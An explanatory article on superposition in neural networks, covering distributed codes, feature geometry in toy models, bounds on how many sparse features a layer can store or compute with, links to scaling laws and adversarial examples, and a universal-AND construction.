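# Superposition and parallel multi-feature representation in neural networks

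## What it means for a network to represent several things at once

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. It repeatedly transforms one list of numbers into another. These lists encode properties of the input, such as that a text is French, that it concerns contract law, or that a quotation is still open. Each such property is called a feature. Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which each can still be read back, which lets a list of a thousand numbers carry more than a thousand features. The term is used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and is unrelated to superposition in quantum mechanics. It bears on the question, older than the current technology, of whether a learned system can hold several features,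 goals or candidate answers in parallel or has to take them one at a time.

### Neurons, layers and tokens

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of trained weights and usually passes the results through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output position of a layer is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. A layer with m neurons produces a vector of m numbers, which is a point in m-dimensional space.

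Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Layers contain two kinds of component that write to the residual stream, attention and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention moves information between positions. It compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP, a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

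A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, the system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent things in a vector is to give each one its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986), a founding text of connectionism, the 1980s programme that modelled thought with networks of simple units. They recommended distributed representations instead, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items.

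Suppose there are n neurons, each either on or off. A local code turns on exactly one neuron for each item, so it can distinguish n items. A distributed code can use all 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. With ten neurons, a local code can distinguish 10 items and a distributed code up to 1,024.

*Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, adapts an example by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to artificial networks. The example has four shapes, each in four colours, making sixteen combinations. A local code, with one neuron for each combination, needs sixteen neurons. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs eight. A dense code needs only four, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers.

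The codes differ when a network must represent two objects at once, such as a red circle and a blue square. The sixteen-neuron code switches on two neurons, one for each object. The eight-neuron code switches on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, but a blue circle and a red square would switch on the same four. The dense code does worst, because it can represent many different objects but only one at a time. If 0011 stands for the red circle and 0101 for the blue square, switching on both patterns gives 0111, which stands for a different object.

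In each case, n neurons have the same 2ⁿ possible patterns, but the codes assign them different meanings. A local code can represent any subset of n items, while a dense code can represent any one of 2ⁿ items but not several at once. Olah describes this as a competition between composition, in which features combine freely, and superposition, in which they share neurons. If features had to combine in every possible way, n on/off neurons could represent only n features.

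Real features fall between the extremes. They are sparse, meaning that a given page of text has only a few of the properties that a page might have. Most combinations of features therefore never occur, and a network can use the capacity this frees. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. For example, a layer of a thousand neurons might carry 10,000 features, and if five are active at a time, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible patterns.

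### Connectionism and mixed selectivity

Hinton and colleagues valued distributed codes more for generalization than for saving neurons. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights that the chimpanzee pattern acts through. The gorilla pattern shares many active units with the chimpanzee pattern, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. When the items are unrelated, this spillover is harmful and is called interference. Perpendicular patterns would eliminate interference, but also the generalization.

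The chapter also notes that a network has difficulty representing "chimpanzee" and "onion" at the same time if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues proposed using a separate group of units for each role, one for whoever does the liking and one for whatever is liked. They also pointed out that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network; the weights only make it possible to recreate it. A network can thus be able to recreate thousands of patterns while only one is active. Imprecise claims about how many things a network "contains" often confuse the number of patterns it can recreate with the number active at once.

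In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky represents several items in the same units by multiplying each item's pattern by a pattern for its role, then adding the results. This method, the tensor product, degrades gradually as the role patterns become less distinct, whereas a set of separate slots works perfectly until the slots run out. Exact recovery requires the role patterns to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than there are units to encode roles. Present-day superposition relies on sparsity to get past this kind of limit.

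In his connectionist account of the mind, Smolensky (1988) attributed serial processing to a conscious rule interpreter, which follows explicit instructions step by step, and attributed perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance to an "intuitive processor". The state of the intuitive processor is a vector of activations, and its concepts are patterns over many units.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found something similar in brains. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, they report that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, which is called mixed selectivity. It is nonlinear when a neuron's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. How common the nonlinear kind is remains unsettled. *More Prominent Nonlinear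 Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited amounts in the two areas it compares.

In both mixed selectivity and superposition, one neuron helps represent several variables, and recovering any of them requires reading the population. A laboratory task has only a few variables and the cortex has many neurons, so the variables don't need to be compressed. Nonlinear mixing spreads them over more dimensions, which lets a simple downstream readout respond to particular combinations. Superposition instead compresses many features into fewer dimensions. Finding a neuron with mixed responses doesn't show which of the two is occurring.

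### Feature directions and superposition

To say precisely what it means to squeeze features into a vector, researchers usually start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and that the activation vector is, approximately, a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

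Here x is the input, h(x) is the activation vector of m numbers, fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i on that input, and wᵢ is the direction of feature i, also a vector of m numbers. If a text is in French and not about dogs, the sum includes the "French" direction, and the "dog" direction has a coefficient of zero.

The hypothesis has a strong version, that all concepts work this way, and a weak version, that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since simple linear methods detect and alter many properties in many models. They also list counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

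To read feature i back, the obvious method is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Inserting the sum above gives

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ (summing over all j other than i)

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features whose directions are not perpendicular to wᵢ. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions must overlap once d exceeds m.

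Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set (their inner product is not zero), and
2. a single decoder can recover every feature in the set from the activation vector to within a chosen tolerance.

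The first condition concerns directions, not neurons. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition. The second condition excludes cases where directions overlap and the information is lost.

How much can be recovered depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible example, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU outputs the first feature as on when h is positive and the second as on when h is negative. It fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², and the decoder accounts for a share 1 − p/(1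 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 1%. A linear decoder never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are. A feature may therefore be present even when a linear readout fails to recover it.

Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of text. The networks gave words that tend to occur together directions that reinforce each other, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This resembles the spillover from chimpanzees to gorillas in the 1986 chapter, and Prieto and colleagues add a formula for when it helps.

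### Three senses of "at once"

In the single-number example, two features are in superposition, and the decoder is wrong only when both are active. Storing many features is evidently different from having many active at once, so the phrase "represent several things at once" needs to be split into separate claims before any experiment can test it.

One meaning is that many features are present in the same vector on the same input. The number that matters is how many features are active and readable together, and it may be a small fraction of d. A serial state, like the dense code for coloured shapes, would instead carry one item at a time. The evidence has to come from individual inputs because averages can mislead. A network that holds item A on half its inputs and item B on the other half can look, on average, like one that always holds both at half strength.

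Representing several things at once can also mean that the same neurons compute many functions in a single pass. Storing features is not enough for this, because a later layer has to turn them into new features, and interference can corrupt the results. Shi and colleagues review theoretical work showing that, for certain families of logical functions, a network needs considerably more width to compute all the outputs than to store them. A serial network would instead compute one function at a time, reusing the same neurons for something else at the next step.

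"At once" can also mean that several alternatives stay open. A text can be both in French and about contract law, but two candidate answers to a sum, or two routes through a maze, exclude each other. A vector that represents both candidates, each with a weight, is a mixture of alternatives. A serial process would instead hold one candidate at a time and replace it if it failed. Hinton and colleagues already had something like this mixture in mind when they wrote that distributed representations fit with many partly suitable rules applying simultaneously, each to the degree that it is relevant. Every forward pass ends with probabilities spread over many tokens, so the interesting cases are those in which the network keeps the alternatives through several steps of working before it settles on one.

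When generating text, a model samples one token at a time, however much information its final vector contains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice conveys fewer than 17 bits, while the residual stream behind it may have thousands of numbers. But at the next position, attention still reads from the vectors at all the earlier positions, so a continuation that wasn't sampled may leave traces that later steps can use.

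This second path only leads upward through the layers. Attention in a given layer reads what earlier positions held at that same depth and writes the result one layer up. The top layer's results at one position can reach the bottom layer at the next only through the sampled token. The layers therefore limit the number of consecutive steps in one forward pass, and a longer chain of reasoning has to go through the text. An ordinary transformer is thus parallel across the width of its vectors and serial from layer to layer, with a narrow serial link from token to token.

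### Readable and used

Most claims about what a network represents begin with a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a named property from activation vectors. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues caution that the information may be left over from earlier processing, that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, and that a powerful enough probe can compute the property itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

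Olah gives the example of a local code with one neuron per coloured shape. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly on this code because it can add up the neurons for the red shapes, even though no part of the code represents red on its own.

Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and measuring the output. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the component of h along a probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (⟨h, w⟩/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In activation patching, they copy that component from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, they add a multiple of w and check whether the output changes as predicted. In work on refusal in language models, researchers can measure how far an activation points along a "refusal" direction, but the evidence that the direction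 influences the model's behavior comes from finding that the model declines more requests when they add the direction and fewer when they remove it.

Interventions have weaknesses too. If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer. Superposition also makes it hard to change one feature alone. Adding αwᵢ to the vector shifts the reading along any other direction wⱼ by α⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, so a behaviour may change because the intervention also altered an overlapping feature. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder does better than guessing. Near the top, changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the explanation also predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

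Claims about parallel representation need slightly more evidence than this. Suppose a probe reads two candidate answers, A and B, from one vector. If the network is using both, then on the same input, weakening A should change the output while B keeps its influence, and weakening B should change the output while A keeps its influence. If only weakening A changes the output, B may be just a by-product that the probe happened to find.

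## A small network that stores five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model, so it is hard to check whether one of its layers holds more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features. The researchers generated lists of random numbers, treated each number as a feature, and trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. They knew the true value of every feature and could read every feature direction off the trained weights, so they could see what the network kept and lost.

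### The network and what it learns

The input is a list f of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The encoder multiplies the list by a table of weights W to give h = Wf, a vector of m numbers, with m smaller than d. Column i of the table is the feature direction wᵢ. The decoder takes the inner product of h with each feature direction, adds a trained number called a bias, and replaces negative results with zero:

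f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is the list of biases, one for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

L = I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + I_d(f_d − f̂_d)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. It models the fact that some features are more useful than others for a real network's task.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an example of a small network that has five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When every feature is always active, the trained network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, where the features in each pair point in opposite directions along the same line. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to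 the corners of a pentagon.

None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² (the second sum running over all pairs i ≠ j)

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and a feature's term in it is zero when the feature's direction has length 1. The second sum is the loss from interference. Storing more than m features never lowers the total loss, so the linear network keeps the m most important ones, however sparse the data are.

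The ReLU changes the cost of interference. At 90% sparsity, about four in five of the non-empty inputs have exactly one active feature. If that feature is i, at full strength, the interference costs

Σ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)² (over all j other than i)

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, the correct value for an absent feature. A small positive overlap also causes no error if a negative bias pushes the reading below zero. Errors remain on inputs with several active features, but these inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

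### Two features in one number

The single-number code from the previous section, h = f₁ − f₂, shows when it helps for two features to share a dimension. Its ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², and it is then off by 1 on each feature. The total risk, the expected squared error summed over both features, is therefore 2p².

The alternative is to use the whole number for one feature and always output 0 for the other. This errs whenever the dropped feature is on, so its risk is p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 1%, the risk is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is fifty times as high. Shi and colleagues, who make this comparison, point out that always outputting the dropped feature's average value, p, instead of 0 lowers the risk to p(1 − p). Sharing is then better only when p < 1/3.

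A linear decoder gets no benefit from sharing. Its 50% limit follows from the variances: h has variance 2p(1 − p), twice that of f₁, and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p). The best linear prediction of f₁ from h therefore accounts for a share

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

of its variance, and the same holds for f₂. The variance lost is p(1 − p) in total. It would lose exactly as much by keeping one feature perfectly and predicting the average for the other.

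Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size at many sparsities, while varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on the two settings, the network dropped the second feature, shared the dimension, or gave the second feature the dimension to itself. For on/off features the boundaries follow from the same arithmetic as before. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the less important one costs min(1, I) × p and sharing costs (1 + I)p², so sharing wins when

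p < min(1, I)/(1 + I)

The threshold is 1/2 when the two features are equally important and 1/11 when one matters ten times as much as the other. At the boundary, the loss curves of two solutions cross, and the best weight for the dropped feature jumps from zero to full length. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. Shi and colleagues describe a comment on that work in which Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly and found another regime. When both features are important and seldom zero, the network can give them the same direction, so that it stores little more than their sum.

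### The pentagon, one input at a time

Suppose five on/off features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours have an inner product of cos 72° = 0.309, and non-neighbours have cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to keep the neighbours' outputs at zero when a single feature is active.

| Features on | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output after the bias and ReLU |
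|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder outputs 0.691 for it and zero for the others, so it identifies the feature but understates its strength. When two neighbours are active, each adds 0.309 to the other's output, which exactly offsets the bias, and both outputs are 1. When two non-neighbours are active, they nearly cancel each other, and the bias reduces both outputs to zero. The decoder instead reports feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive.

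Changing the network's settings would not remove this last error. Longer directions help correct the understated strength. If every direction is about 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.447, a single active feature reads exactly 1, although two neighbouring features that are active together each read 1.45. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do lengthen their directions to compensate for a negative bias. But with directions of length 1 and no bias, feature 2 reads 0.618 when it is off and features 1 and 3 are on, and only 0.191 when it is on together with feature 4, so any bias negative enough to suppress the false reading also suppresses the true one.

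Turning features 1 and 3 fully on produces the same vector as turning on feature 2 at strength 0.618. Feature strengths in the original experiment vary between 0 and 1, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart. A better decoder would help only if features were always fully on or fully off.

This network therefore stores five features, but it can reliably represent only one active feature at a time, or two if they are neighbours. It works on average because the inputs it handles badly are rare. If each feature is on 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have one active feature and about 1% have exactly two that are not neighbours.

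Which features fit in a vector together, and how many, depends on the training data as well as on m and d. Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together and others never do so. Features that never co-occur ended up pointing in opposite directions, where they would cancel only if both were active. Features that always co-occur took perpendicular directions when there was room and neighbouring ones when there wasn't. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten co-occurring features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. Such a network can carry all ten features of either set at once with little interference, even though it stores twenty features in ten dimensions.

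### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. A member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, and the five of them use up the two dimensions. The fractions can never add up to more than m.

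Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they raised the sparsity, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few values instead of falling smoothly. These values correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, a solid with eight corners. The average stayed at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, which suggests that antipodal pairs are an especially good solution. Larger arrangements tended to break up into small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other, so only a few others can interfere with any given feature.

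The shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. In the sparse case, the network also has to spread points over a sphere to minimize a penalty on closeness. The shapes deform when features differ. If one feature in a pentagon is rarer than the rest, the other four directions move toward it. When it is about 2.5 times as rare, the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature.

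Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a similar model with a quadratic output instead of a ReLU, and Shi and colleagues report that it has one large shared block instead of the small polygons. The general result, that a trained model stores more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, is better established than any particular shape.

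### How small the overlaps can be

Some overlap is unavoidable once d exceeds m, and the Welch bound says how much. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two satisfies

max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

For five directions in a plane, the Welch bound is 0.61. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, so it doesn't reach the bound. It does minimize the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, which cannot be less than d(d − m)/m, or 7.5 here. The Welch bound ignores the sign of an overlap, but a ReLU decoder treats positive and negative overlaps very differently. The pentagon's large overlaps are all negative, which does no harm when one feature is active, and its positive overlaps are only 0.31.

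The bound is much lower in high-dimensional spaces. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.03, and adding more features never raises it above 1/√m, or 0.032. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the number of directions whose overlaps all stay below any fixed tolerance grows exponentially with m.

### How many dimensions a decoder needs

Small overlaps add up when several features are active. Suppose k features are active in m dimensions, and each overlaps a particular absent feature by about 1/√m. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the reading for the absent feature is about k/√m, and keeping this below a fixed error takes about k² dimensions. If the signs vary at random, most of the interference cancels, the reading is closer to √(k/m), and about k dimensions are enough. The required width therefore depends on whether the decoder must handle every possible combination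 of active features or only typical ones, and on how well it can reduce interference.

The worse figure applies to any single linear readout that must work for every combination. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that features lie along directions from the stronger claim that a linear map can read them back, and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for satisfying both. For d features with k active at once, about k² log d dimensions are sufficient, and roughly k² are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound holds for any joint design of the encoder and readout, provided that k is small compared with d. With k fixed, the number of features that a linear readout can handle still grows exponentially with the width, so the required width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on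 how many are stored.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, does better with a more elaborate decoder. Many lists of feature values would produce the same h, and the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few active features. According to Levine, this recovers every list with at most k active features exactly if W changes the squared length of every list with at most 2k active features by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with δ below 1/√2. A random W very probably meets this condition once m exceeds a constant times k log(d/k). With a million possible features and 100 active, and ignoring constants, k log(d/k) is about 900, while k² log d is about 140,000.

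Two dimensions are too few for this method to reliably recover which features are active together in the pentagon. Given the vector for features 1 and 3, the search would return feature 2 at strength 0.618, because that total strength is smaller than the total of 2 for features 1 and 3.

The toy network's own decoder, a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, lies between these extremes. It is also closer to what one layer of a real network can do in a single step, since the search takes many steps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse it for on/off features, asking only that the decoder switch on exactly the right ones. Their result for worst-case inputs is easy to see when all overlaps have the same size μ and both signs occur. An absent feature can read as high as kμ, while a present one can read as low as 1 − (k − 1)μ. A bias can separate the two only if

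(2k − 1)μ < 1

When d is much larger than m, directions that meet the Welch bound exactly have μ close to 1/√m, so the limit is about √m/2 active features. The proof also covers unequal overlaps. For the pentagon, it guarantees recovery when one feature is active but not when two are, as the worked example suggests. Random directions do nearly as well as the best ones, with a limit of order √(m/log d).

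If each feature is instead on independently with the same probability, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the decoder very probably gets every feature right, as long as the expected number of active features is well below m/log d. The result requires evenly spread directions with small overlaps. In their example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every overlap has magnitude 1/7. The worst-case guarantee covers at most three active features, but they show an input with six that the decoder recovers perfectly.

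| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width needed for k active features out of d |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination | About k², up to logarithmic factors |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU, on/off features | Every combination | About k², up to logarithmic factors |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU, on/off features | Almost all random combinations | Of order k log d |
| Search for the smallest total | Every combination | Of order k log(d/k) |

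On typical inputs, the simple decoder needs about as little width as the elaborate one. It can fail on unusual combinations of features whose interference all points in the same direction. These results assume that the decoder knows the feature directions, and finding those directions in a trained model is a separate problem. The results also cover only recovering stored features, which is easier than computing new features from them.

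### Superposition and scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, falls as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference between overlapping features is part of the reason.

Liu and colleagues trained the toy network with features of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. With ordinary decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. The loss then came from the features left out, and how it fell with the width m depended on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1). When they reversed the decay, so that it pushed every direction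 towards length 1, the network stored all the features with overlaps. The loss then fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because squared overlaps between well-spread directions average about 1/m and the squared error scales with them. The loss fell faster than this only when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5.

In the same experiments, the loss at a fixed width rose roughly in proportion to the average number of features active at once. Each additional active feature makes the readout noisier, but Liu and colleagues saw no point at which the network suddenly failed.

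They then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final table of weights that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Excluding the part of the loss that extra width cannot remove, the loss fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

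The agreement is suggestive, but the evidence that overlap causes the loss comes only from the toy network, where Liu and colleagues changed the amount of superposition at a fixed width and the loss changed. In the language models, they measured overlaps only at the output head, so the result is little evidence about features in the middle layers. The overlap measurement is also a weak test, since directions chosen at random have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues only conjecture that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. A stronger test would change the overlap between features in a language model at a fixed width and check whether the loss changed by the predicted amount.

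### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would see no relevant difference. Superposition may explain why this works. A decoder with a negative bias relies on interference staying small, which it does on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an unusual combination of features whose interference adds up. For instance, a hundred features at a fifth of full strength, each overlapping a target feature by 0.03, together add 0.6 to the target's reading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes this argument and notes that the guarantees of compressed sensing likewise apply to random conditions but not adversarial ones. In the original toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

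Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in a classifier whose correct answers they could always calculate. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. To push its answer from class b to class a with the smallest possible change, an attacker should alter the evidence for each class i in proportion to

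⟨wᵢ, w_a − w_b⟩

Only the evidence for a and b matters if the directions are perpendicular, but if they overlap, the attacker can also change the answer with evidence for unrelated classes. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct class stayed the same.

Shi and colleagues ran a standard attack program, which repeatedly nudges the input in whatever direction most increases the network's error, and compared the results with the formula's predictions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. Random changes scored about 0. The geometry also explained why attacks designed for one network often fool another. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of directions, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5%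 to 98%. In a further control, the network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

These controls are good evidence that superposition is enough to make this kind of network vulnerable. The last control is less informative than it looks, because a network with a dimension for every class can add up the evidence exactly, leaving no errors for an attacker to find. It also changes the network's width, so it doesn't compare networks of equal width with and without overlapping features.

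The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step of vision transformers and found that attacks followed the overlaps between class directions more closely as the layer got narrower. But they treated the classes as the features and did not identify the internal features that the attacks exploited. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in the settings they studied, but not necessary, because other causes exist.

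*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that superposition may be a primary cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Its evidence from a full-sized image network is indirect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for estimating unknown features, reconstructs the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks. If the resistant networks were harder to attack because they represented fewer features, training against attacks should reduce the number of features. But Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Bereska and colleagues (2025) in which the estimated number sometimes goes up. Both results rest on estimates of features that nobody can check directly, so it is still unknown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from superposition.

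## Computing many logical ANDs with shared neurons

The pentagon network stores five features and outputs them unchanged. A useful network must also combine features. For example, it might infer from "this text is French" and "this text is about contract law" that terms from French law are likely. The simplest combination is the logical AND, which is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computation in superposition means computing more functions than there are neurons. The functions share neurons, and the network relies on sparsity to keep them from interfering.

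### Why storage is not enough

A linear readout of stored features can't compute the AND of two features, because it adds up a fixed contribution from each active feature. The output must be 0 when only one of the two is active, so each contribution must be 0. Their sum is then also 0 when both are active, but an AND requires 1. Extra dimensions don't help, because the readout is still linear.

One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features, f₁ and f₂, as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). Computing the AND of every pair this way would take d(d − 1)/2 neurons for d features, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

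Such a neuron also needs inputs that closely match the feature values. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) considers points in a square, where feature 1 is on if the horizontal coordinate is positive and feature 2 is on if the vertical coordinate is positive. A straight line separates on from off for each feature, but points can lie arbitrarily close to that line, and no single MLP layer can make the AND of the two features linearly separable. The paper therefore counts a feature as represented only if a linear readout gives its value to within a fixed error ε on every allowed input.

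### The universal-AND construction

Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs of d on/off inputs, of which at most k are on at once. In their solution, each neuron connects to each input with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both inputs.

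Suppose four neurons connect to both input 1 and input 2. Neuron A also connects to input 5, B to inputs 7 and 9, C to inputs 3 and 8, and D to inputs 4 and 6.

| Inputs on | A | B | C | D | Average | Correct AND of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

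When inputs 1 and 3 are on, neuron C gives a false positive for the AND of inputs 1 and 2, because it responds to both pairs in exactly the same way. The other three neurons are correct, so a cutoff at one half still gives the right answer. If input 7 is also on, two of the four neurons are wrong and the reading is ambiguous. Neuron C should respond to inputs 1 and 3, because it also helps compute the AND of that pair and of four others.

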